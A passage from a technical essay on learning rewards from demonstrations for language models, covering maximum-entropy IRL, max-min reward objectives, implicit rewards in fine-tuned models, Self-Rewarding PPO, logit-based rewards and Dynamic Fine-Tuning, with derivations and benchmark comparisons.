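$$\sum_{j} f(s_j,y_j)=\lambda\log\pi(y\mid x)+v(x)$$

So the policy determines the reward of a whole answer up to a term that depends only on the prompt, but it doesn't determine how that reward is spread over the tokens. With a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, the first term becomes β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), and the prompt-only term is the same one that cancelled in the derivation of DPO. The prompt-only term does no harm in training, because the policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt. But because of it, we can't use the reward to compare answers to different prompts, such as a bear story and an answer to a tax question.

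A more serious difficulty is that we don't know the demonstrators' policy. Cao and colleagues estimate it by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, which works if every state keeps recurring. But demonstration datasets often have only one answer per prompt. Many policies and many rewards are compatible with such data, so the inferred reward depends heavily on which rewards the learner considers.

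### Maximum-entropy IRL and taxi routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the reward severely. They wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and they assumed that the reward for a route ζ is a weighted sum of 22 features *f*<sub>ζ</sub>, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They then looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of the drivers' actual routes. Many distributions do. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, since it expresses no preference between routes beyond what the match requires. With θ for the weights, it has the form

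$$P(\zeta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

Routes with the same reward are equally likely. This is the optimal policy of the penalised RLHF objective, with β equal to 1 and a reference model that treats all routes alike. Finding the weights that match the features is also the same problem as finding the weights that make the drivers' routes most probable, which gives the method its other name, maximum-likelihood IRL. The gradient of the log-likelihood is simple:

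$$\nabla_\theta \log\text{-likelihood}=\tilde f-\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim P}\big[f_\zeta\big]$$

The first term is the average of the features over the demonstrated routes, and the second is the average the current model predicts. If drivers cover 6 miles of interstate on a typical trip and the model predicts 4, a training step raises the weight on interstate miles. Training stops when the averages agree.

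The data were GPS records from 25 drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the real route's distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Two earlier IRL methods scored between 75.3% and 77.7%.

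The experiment by Ziebart and colleagues shows how compact a reward can be. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and a cloned policy would have to learn which way to turn at each junction for each destination, whereas the same few reward weights cover all of them. Ziebart and colleagues did not compare their method with plain cloning, so the experiment does not show that inferring a reward beats imitation.

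### From demonstrations to a max-min problem

Li and colleagues carry this idea over to language models. A neural network *r*(*x*, *y*) replaces the weighted features, and the reference model replaces the assumption that all routes start out equal. They look for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely:

$$\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_r=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,\tilde y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

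This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another. Taken literally, it would require a complete run of reinforcement learning to evaluate each candidate reward. Li and colleagues turn it into something more practical, beginning with the closed form of the optimal policy:

$$\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_r(x)$$

The reference model's log-probability does not depend on the reward, so it can be dropped. The aim is now to maximise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*)/β over the demonstrations minus the average of log *Z*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) over the prompts. The sum inside *Z*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) is too long to compute, but β log *Z*<sub>r</sub>(*x*) is also the highest value that the penalised objective can reach on a prompt. Dividing by β gives

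$$\log Z_r(x)=\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{r(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big\}$$

Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negative, so the whole problem becomes

$$\max_{r}\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\tilde y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

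In this formula, *y* is a demonstration and *ỹ* is the policy's own answer. The minimisation over π is the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. The maximisation over *r* raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers that of the policy's answers. With the bear prompt, the reward rises for the labeller's story and falls for the model's story. The model then shifts towards whatever now scores best, and the process repeats.

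The gradient for the reward has the same shape as in the taxi problem. Write φ for the parameters of the reward model:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,\tilde y)\big]\Big)$$

It vanishes when the policy's answers and the demonstrations pull the reward model equally hard in opposite directions.

Li and colleagues point out that this resembles training on comparisons, because the objective contains the difference between the rewards of two answers. But no labeller has compared the answers, so if the model writes a better story than the labeller did, the update still lowers the reward of the model's story. The difference also enters the formula directly, without the sigmoid of the Bradley–Terry loss, so against a fixed policy the reward model could improve the objective indefinitely by widening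 the gap. To prevent this, either the policy must adapt as the reward changes, or the reward must be limited.

### Three possible answers

Such limits explain an example that Li and colleagues use to show the advantage of their formulation. There is one prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is *y*<sub>3</sub>. SFT raises the probability of *y*<sub>3</sub> to 1. For the IRL solution, they assume that rewards lie between 0 and *R*. The best choice gives *y*<sub>3</sub> the full *R* and the others nothing, so that

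$$\pi_r(y_3)=\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}},\qquad \pi_r(y_1)=\pi_r(y_2)=\frac{1}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

The result depends on how large *R* is relative to β:

| | *y*<sub>1</sub> | *y*<sub>2</sub> | *y*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IRL, *R*/β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| IRL, *R*/β = 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| IRL, *R*/β = 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.987 |
| IRL, *R*/β = 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 |
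| SFT | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Li and colleagues regard the probability left on *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> as a benefit, because a few demonstrations should not erase a pretrained model's useful knowledge. That is reasonable, but the benefit comes from the cap on the reward. As *R* grows, the IRL solution approaches SFT's. More generally, any policy π that gives every answer some probability is optimal for the reward β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). So if the reward can be any function, choosing the reward whose optimal policy best fits the demonstrations is equivalent to choosing the policy that best fits them, which is what SFT does.

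The cap limits how much training can change the odds between two answers to a factor of *e*<sup>R/β</sup>, which is 7.4 when *R*/β is 2. Developers could get the same three probabilities without any reward by label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on outputs it did not see. A cap this tight would also be useless for real answers. A reference model could easily give the labeller's bear story a probability of *e*<sup>−300</sup>, and multiplying its odds by 7.4 would still leave it negligible. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of one point changes the odds by a factor of *e*<sup>50</sup>. If inferring a reward is to help a language model, developers must restrict which differences between answers can affect the reward, as the 22 features did for the taxi drivers, and not just limit its size.

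### How a detour can help when it adds no information

A more general objection is that inferring a reward adds no information about what humans want. The demonstrations are the only human data at this stage, and both the reward and the model trained on it are derived from them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) puts this in terms of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any.

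Most of the proofs behind the objection concern preference data. Suppose the rewards that the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities that the available policies give to answers. One developer fits a policy π̂ directly to the comparisons, treating its log-probabilities as scores. Another fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then optimises a policy against it perfectly, with an entropy bonus. They end up with the same policy. Both minimised the same loss over the same set of functions, so the second developer's reward is log π̂, and the policy that maximises expected log π̂ plus entropy is π̂. With a reference model and slightly stronger assumptions, RLHF and DPO also produce the same policy.

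Another of their results is about demonstrations. Imagine a method that raises the log-probability of a demonstration at each step and lowers that of an answer just sampled from the policy. On average, the lowering does nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)\big]=\sum_{\tilde y}\nabla\pi(\tilde y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The expected update therefore equals SFT's. The method is a linear version of SPIN, an algorithm that trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers. The result shows that contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers is not enough to improve on imitation, though it does not cover nonlinear losses or a separate reward model.

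Li and colleagues use the traditional argument for on-policy training, which is that it teaches a policy to recover from its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models, which cannot take back a token once they have written it. Their objection may be too strict for reasoning models, which often correct an earlier step in later text, but it is hard to see how a short summary could recover from a bad opening.

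Swamy and colleagues answer that a learner can be short of data or computation even when no information is missing. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. In many problems, checking a solution is easier than producing one, and for these a reward may be a simpler function than the policy that maximises it. In their example of a maze, a few routes that reach the exit without passing through a wall are enough to show what counts as success, whereas a policy must specify which way to go from every cell.

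The equivalence between rewards and policies hides this difference. To get from a policy to a reward, one takes a logarithm. Going the other way is hard, because each token's score has to reflect everything that could follow it. For a reward *r* on whole answers, with the entropy bonus at a weight of 1, the right score for token *a* after text *s* is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\,\text{ beginning with }\,(s,a)}\exp r(y)$$

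where the sum runs over every possible continuation. Fitting a policy directly means learning *Q* from the data. Fitting a reward means learning only *r* from the data and leaving the rest to reinforcement learning.

In this view, learning a reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct fitting considers every policy the network can represent. Swamy and colleagues proved that two-stage training finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the comparisons, provided the network can represent the relevant optima. They attribute the underlying argument to Ng and Russell, who implicitly assumed that there are far fewer candidate rewards than policies. That assumption appears to fail for language models, whose reward models are often as large as their policies. Swamy and colleagues reply that large networks tend to need fewer examples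 to learn simple functions than complicated ones, so a simple reward should still be easier to learn.

### The experiments on preference data

To test this, Swamy and colleagues used the Reddit summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues and open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The direct method was DPO on the human comparisons. For the indirect method, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same SFT checkpoint, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and ran DPO with the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as winner and loser. Both methods used the same optimiser and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the indirect method won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. The indirect method even improved a policy already trained with DPO on those comparisons.

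They then tried to rule out other explanations:

- **Better regularisation.** The gap appeared even though both methods used the same penalty for leaving the reference model.
- **Easier optimisation with more samples.** Adding prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the generated training data and barely changed the win rate.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** The detour still improved a DPO policy when all the training summaries came from the SFT model alone.
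- **Better generalisation by reward models.** Separate reward models did predict held-out preferences better than scores read off a policy's log-probabilities, and they were better at picking the best of several new summaries. But they were already better on familiar data, which itself needs explaining.

If the simplicity explanation is right and judging summaries is easier than writing them, a small reward model should be enough. Reward models much smaller than the policy did pick summaries about as well as larger ones. The detour through a reward model should also lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, which Swamy and colleagues tested in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, which left hardly any sequence to plan, the detour added at most about one point. They also replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order,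 with a reference summary. The detour added nothing in this case, because a judge has to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but they don't rule out other explanations. Two-word summaries may offer little to improve. A reward model might be bad at learning ROUGE-L, and then it wouldn't be expected to help. The ROUGE-L scores did have room to rise, since Swamy and colleagues raised them slightly with a second pass of ordinary DPO.

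Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of the explanation. They too found that implicit rewards like DPO's often rank answers worse than separate reward models do, but they proved that an implicit reward can rank right answers above wrong ones without the policy learning to produce right ones. If a model finds a correct solution once in a billion attempts, making correct solutions seven times as likely is enough to rank them above the others, but the model still almost never finds one. In their experiment, a Pythia model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time on new networks, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet its policy never produced a correct cycle.

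Razin and colleagues trace the usual weakness of implicit rewards to their reliance on specific words. Raising the probability of one answer raises the probability of its particular words, but may not raise the probability of a paraphrase. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the text, which paraphrases are more likely to share. In tests on six models, implicit rewards did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

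This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why separate reward models rank summaries better. It is less of a problem for their larger claim that direct fitting can leave a policy unable to produce outputs that its own scores rate as good. The Hamiltonian experiment is an extreme example of this failure.

### Whether the argument carries over to demonstrations

Those experiments all concern comparisons. Swamy and colleagues write that an analogous argument would work for SFT and cite studies in which interactive training beat plain imitation, but they ran no experiments on demonstrations.

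The idea of a narrower search applies directly to Li and colleagues' objective, which is by construction a search for the policy that best fits the demonstrations among those that are optimal for some available reward. If simple rewards are easier to learn, this search could need fewer demonstrations than SFT.

Learning a reward from demonstrations is harder than learning one from comparisons. In RLHF, the reward model trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, without generating any. In the max-min problem, the rejected answers are the policy's own, and they change whenever the reward does. The learner therefore has to keep solving the hard problem, generation, in order to solve the supposedly easy one, learning the reward. A simple reward may also rely on the wrong difference between the labellers' answers and the policy's. If the labellers' bear stories run to 500 words and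 the model's to 200, length alone separates them very well.

Restricting the reward can also make the policy worse. In the counterexample by Joshi and colleagues, maximum likelihood selects the false standard A over the true standard B only because A accepts slightly fewer answers. If these two standards are the only candidate rewards in Li and colleagues' objective, the reference model is uniform and β is small, then the optimal policy for each reward spreads its probability evenly over the answers that the standard accepts. The objective therefore selects A, and the resulting policy is wrong 99% of the time. SFT with no restriction on the policy would have learned to repeat the demonstrated answer and been right every time. Maximum-likelihood IRL assumes that demonstrators choose between equally good answers in proportion to the reference model's probabilities, which is false of a person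 who habitually gives the same answer.

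## The reward already present in a supervised fine-tuned model

Solving the max-min problem requires training a reward model and a policy against each other. Several papers propose skipping this, on the grounds that an SFT model already contains a reward learned from the demonstrations. In one sense every language model contains a reward, since any policy that gives every answer nonzero probability is optimal for some reward. The value of these proposals depends on whether the SFT model's reward measures answer quality, and whether further training on it achieves anything that SFT has not.

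### Two rewards in the RLHF optimum

When the reference model is the SFT model, the optimal RLHF policy is proportional to π<sub>SFT</sub> exp(*r*/β). Multiplying and dividing by the probabilities of the pretrained base model gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[r(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

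RLHF on top of SFT therefore has the same optimum as RLHF on the base model with two rewards added together. One is the reward learned from comparisons. The other is an implicit reward like DPO's, except that it comes from demonstrations. Take a prompt with two possible answers and set β to 1:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SFT model's probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
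| Reward from demonstrations (log ratio) | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| Reward from comparisons | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Final policy's probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The first answer gains 1.39 points over the second from the demonstrations and loses 1 point from the comparisons, so it still leads by 0.39.

β sets how much the SFT model's implicit reward counts relative to the learned reward, by converting differences in log-probability into reward points. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, the first answer's lead from the demonstrations shrinks to 0.03 points, and the final policy almost always gives the second answer. SFT can matter more for long answers, because it can change their log-probability by 100 or more, which is worth at least 2 points even at that β. Developers choose β to limit reward exploitation, and this also determines the weight given to demonstrations. Methods that fit one reward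 to both demonstrations and preference data have to choose that weight explicitly.

The decomposition is an identity, so it holds even if the demonstrations are bad. The log ratio measures quality only if demonstrators behave as though they drew answers from the base model and favoured the better ones. Maximum-likelihood IRL makes the same assumption.

### Training on the log ratio

A developer who believes in this reward can optimise it directly. With the base model as the reference and a penalty weight of 1, that would be pointless, since the optimum is the SFT model itself. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, start from the SFT model and use a penalty weight λ of 0.2 or 0.5. If the penalty is for moving away from the SFT model, as is usual, the optimum is

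$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

In the two-answer example, a λ of 0.5 raises the first answer from 80% to 98%. The method extrapolates: whatever SFT made more likely becomes more likely still. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the demonstrations.
2. Define the reward of an answer as the log ratio of its probabilities under the SFT model and the base model.
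3. Sample answers from the policy, give each its reward at the final token, and update the policy with PPO.

The prompts in the third step don't need demonstrations, which helps when prompts are plentiful and good answers are scarce. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the 326,000 demonstrations in Tulu-v2-mix and took the prompts for PPO from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, without using its preferences. They tested the models on following precise instructions (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and conversation (AlpacaEval). The AlpacaEval column below gives win rates corrected for length.

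| Mistral-7B | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.6 | 37.3 | 0.1 | 21.8 |
| SFT, 2 passes | 42.5 | 46.5 | 9.0 | 30.0 |
| SFT, 6 passes | 39.2 | 29.0 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| SPIN | 45.1 | 43.0 | 5.8 | 28.3 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 47.6 | 46.9 | 12.5 | 32.4 |

More SFT hurt performance where training on the log ratio improved it, although mathematics scores barely changed. Training on the log ratio raised Llama-3-8B's IFEval score from 28.4 to 41.5, while PPO with a publicly available preference reward model reached only 31.1. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that their reward is more sensitive to small changes in the model's own answers. But they don't report how the preference reward model did on AlpacaEval, where one would expect it to do best. Their method also lowered Llama's GPQA score from 25.7 to 18.3 when the model reasoned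 step by step.

I would expect the reward to favour long answers, and the mathematics explains why.

When the SFT model writes an answer, the average log ratio at each token is a KL divergence between the two models' predictions. This is never negative, so an extra token usually adds reward. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded each token separately, this incentive made the answers grow longer and longer. Moving the whole reward to the final token stabilised training. Without discounting, however, an answer's total reward is the same either way, so the incentive to write longer answers remains, even if PPO learns to exploit it more slowly.

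Their results fit this suspicion. In a second experiment, the SFT data also included 9,000 GPT-4 answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Self-Rewarding PPO then raised Llama's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.3% to 23.5%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the reward generalises poorly if the base model is small, the demonstrations are bad or the SFT model has overfitted.

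### A reward in the logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that even the comparison with a base model is unnecessary. They read a reward from the logits, the scores that a language model converts into token probabilities. An IRL method called inverse soft Q-learning looks for scores *Q*(*s*, *a*), one for each token *a* after text *s*, that maximise the following quantity over the demonstrated tokens:

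$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\Big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\Big],\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a')}{\alpha}\Big)$$

Here α is the weight of an entropy bonus. The expression in brackets is α times the log-probability of the demonstrated token, so maximising the sum is the same problem as next-token prediction. The logits of a trained model are therefore a valid solution for *Q*. Since *Q* counts both a token's own reward and the value of what can follow, subtracting the value of the next state *s*′ leaves the reward:

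$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')$$

This has the same form as the formula of Cao and colleagues, so the *V* terms of successive tokens cancel, and the total reward ranks answers to the same prompt by log-probability alone. The split of that reward among tokens is again arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities and training loss unchanged, but it changes *V* there and so moves reward from one token to its neighbour. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for SFT, removes the value terms, and measures each token's reward relative to a baseline.

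Li, Xu and colleagues prove that if the model's log-probabilities are close to the expert's, its reward predicts preferences almost as well as the true reward does. The proof assumes that the expert's log-probabilities already equal the true reward, up to scale and a term for the prompt. This requires more than near-optimal demonstrations, because it also makes equally good answers equally likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the requirement only as near-optimal demonstrations. Suppose a model gives 1% probability to a wrong answer with one wording, and 0.1% to each of 500 wordings of the right answer. The model is right half the time, but using log-probability as the reward would score the wrong answer 2.3 points above every wording of the right one.

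According to a second theorem, reinforcement learning on this reward reduces the effect of compounding error, so that it grows linearly with an answer's length instead of quadratically. But the theorem compares two upper bounds, and Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning may do much better than its bound. Extracting a reward from the new policy and training again would change nothing, because that policy is already optimal for the original reward.

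### The benchmark results

Li, Xu and colleagues derived a reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no further training. They tested it on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers and guessing scores 50%.

| | Average | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from logits | 70.2 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 |
| Skywork reward model (8B) | 70.1 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 |
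| Nemotron reward model (340B) | 69.5 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 |
| Same Qwen model, asked whether the answer is good | 64.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 |

On average, the reward does as well as reward models trained on human preferences, though it needs no training of its own. But it does no better than guessing on the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Asking the same model to judge those pairs works better. In mathematics and code, where correctness matters most, the reward is only slightly better than chance.

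Two choices complicate the result further. The Instruct model had already been through preference training, so its logits contain more than a reward learned from demonstrations. Li, Xu and colleagues also gave early tokens more weight, multiplying the weight by 0.93 with each token until it reached a minimum of 0.03. In a 300-token answer, the first 49 tokens carry about 65% of the total weight. With these weights, the *V* terms no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on the arbitrary part of the logits, and the theorem about rankings does not cover it.

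The reward responds to instructions. With a system prompt for academic writing, it scored the preferred answer higher in 77% of academic pairs but only 53% of entertainment pairs. Each of the four versions tested did best on its own domain.

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In an example from Li, Xu and colleagues, the original model drifts into writing Python code and invents its output, while the trained model solves the problem cleanly. Training the model to favour text it already finds likely would fix much of this rambling, whether or not the reward measures mathematical quality.

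For open-ended writing, the same tendency is a defect. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that using an SFT model's log-probability as a reward for writing produces a "triviality bias", a pull towards bland, predictable text. The proposed correction uses a log ratio between the fine-tuned specialist and a generalist model, like the one in Self-Rewarding PPO, and adjusts that ratio according to each token's probability.

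### SFT as reward learning with a missing penalty

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use the hidden reward to improve SFT itself. They start with the problem of finding a policy that matches the demonstrators, as measured by some divergence, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. This is equivalent to searching over rewards while keeping the policy optimal for the current reward. They then substitute in DPO's formula for the reward. If the divergence is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the result is SFT's objective plus terms that they treat as constants.

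The derivation uses a formula for total variation that holds only for rewards between −½ and ½, but Wang and colleagues let rewards take any value. As in the example with three answers, only this cap makes the solution differ from SFT's. SFT does learn an implicit reward, but it doesn't minimise total variation.

Their practical point survives. The base model's log-probability enters SFT's objective as a constant, so its gradient contains nothing to hold the policy near the base model. They tried two remedies. One was a lower learning rate, 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for Llama-3-8B and 10<sup>−6</sup> for Mistral-7B instead of the usual 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. The other was to derive new losses from different divergences. Write *z* for the log ratio of policy to base model plus a value term. SFT in effect maximises *z*, while the new losses maximise

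$$z-\frac{z^2}{4}\;\;\text{(Pearson)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-\frac{1}{1+z}\;\;\text{(squared Hellinger)}$$

The Pearson version stops raising a demonstration's probability when *z* reaches 2. At that point the Hellinger version still pushes, but with a ninth of its initial force. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after each kind of SFT and then DPO:

| | Usual SFT | Lower learning rate | Pearson | Squared Hellinger |
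|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 19.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.6 |

Both new losses gave slightly worse models before DPO, so a better SFT score does not guarantee a better final model. Most of the improvement came from the lower learning rate, which developers could have found by tuning without a theory of rewards. But when a DPO variant called SimPO followed SFT, the lower rate reduced Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 22.6 to 14.9.

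### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, recast SFT as reinforcement learning by a different route. A policy-gradient algorithm samples answers and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. For a demonstration *y*\*, SFT's gradient can be written in the same form:

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^{*}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^{*}]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

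The reward implicit in supervised fine-tuning is zero unless the sample copies the demonstration exactly, in which case it is one divided by the demonstration's probability under the model. Wu and colleagues argue that this produces huge, unstable updates when the model assigns a demonstration a low probability. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which training treats as a constant. The change takes one line of code and gives the same gradient as maximising the token's probability instead of its log-probability.

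The talk of huge updates is misleading. If the demonstrated token has probability *p*, SFT raises its logit with a force of 1 − *p*, which can never exceed 1. Under DFT the force is *p*(1 − *p*):

| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DFT therefore works mainly by ignoring tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The experiments also suggest that the derivation doesn't explain why DFT works, because the weighting helped only when applied token by token. The derivation weights each demonstration by the probability of the whole answer, but when Wu and colleagues did that, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8 on five mathematics benchmarks, about the same as with no training.

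With that version, DFT, the model averaged 31.6 after training on 100,000 mathematics demonstrations, compared with 18.0 after SFT and 15.9 before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B reached 11.0 with DFT and 6.3 with SFT. DFT outscored SFT at all four learning rates tested, and also when the demonstrations came from a better dataset, by 38.2 to 29.2. On HumanEval, a programming test, SFT lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7.

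Part of DFT's gain in mathematics may come from how Wu and colleagues sampled answers. They used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. DFT pushes many of these probabilities towards 0 or 1, and a lower temperature also favours likely tokens, without any training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.1 on the MATH-500 benchmark in Wu and colleagues' tests but 63.0 in those of Li, Xu and colleagues, who used a temperature of 0.6. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, so comparing SFT and DFT at several temperatures would help test this explanation.

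DFT fails where the demonstrations contain facts the model hasn't learned. A token to which the model assigns low probability may be noise, but it may also be what the demonstration was meant to teach. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

Later work mostly confirms this trade-off. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two methods on synthetic tasks of controlled difficulty. DFT had a smaller performance gap between familiar and new examples, but it fit highly complex data poorly. *PriFT* (2026) found that DFT moves further from the pretrained model than SFT does, because its token weights come from the model being trained. Tokens with high probability get more weight, which makes them more likely and raises their weight again.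 The paper recommends taking the token weights from a frozen pretrained model instead.

Theorists disagree about how much DFT fixes. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT optimises a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective than SFT does, but also describes "fundamental limitations". *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) argues that reweighting only changes how strongly the model imitates, and doesn't determine which other tokens should share the remaining probability. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) samples alternatives to each demonstrated token and penalises them, even when they are good synonyms.

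### Change in probability and quality

The log ratio measures how much SFT changed an answer's probability, which can differ greatly from how good the answer is. Suppose the base model gives a short correct answer 60% of the time and SFT raises this to 66%, for a log ratio of 0.1. Suppose SFT also raises the probability of the same answer with a cheerful opening line from 0.1% to 5%, for a log ratio of 3.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap corresponds to a 98% preference for the cheerful version, even though it only reflects how rarely the base model wrote in that style.

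SFT and DPO may share a formula for the reward, but they changed the model in conflicting ways when Wang and colleagues alternated between them. Alternating should be harmless if both stages improve one underlying reward. Wang and colleagues split both datasets into four parts. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.1%, 11.9% and 13.3% after the first three rounds of DPO, but each time the next round of SFT brought it back to about 5%. The fourth round of DPO failed to raise it again. Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses also gave poor results.

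Wang and colleagues also tested whether logits estimate the value of a partial answer. They compared how several models ranked the steps of solutions to mathematics problems and found that the rankings were all positively correlated. This is weak evidence, since models with similar training can agree and still be wrong. In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues say that confidence scores based on token probabilities are often miscalibrated, and they look for signs of correctness in the model's internal states instead.

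There is even less direct evidence on the SFT-to-base ratio. The weakness that Razin and colleagues found in implicit rewards learned from comparisons may be worse here, since SFT doesn't train on rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues report how well policies perform after training on the ratio, but not how often the ratio is higher for the answer people prefer. This would be easy to test, because the preference dataset they took their prompts from also contains rated answers.

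## Training against the model's own samples: RFT, IRFT and SPIN

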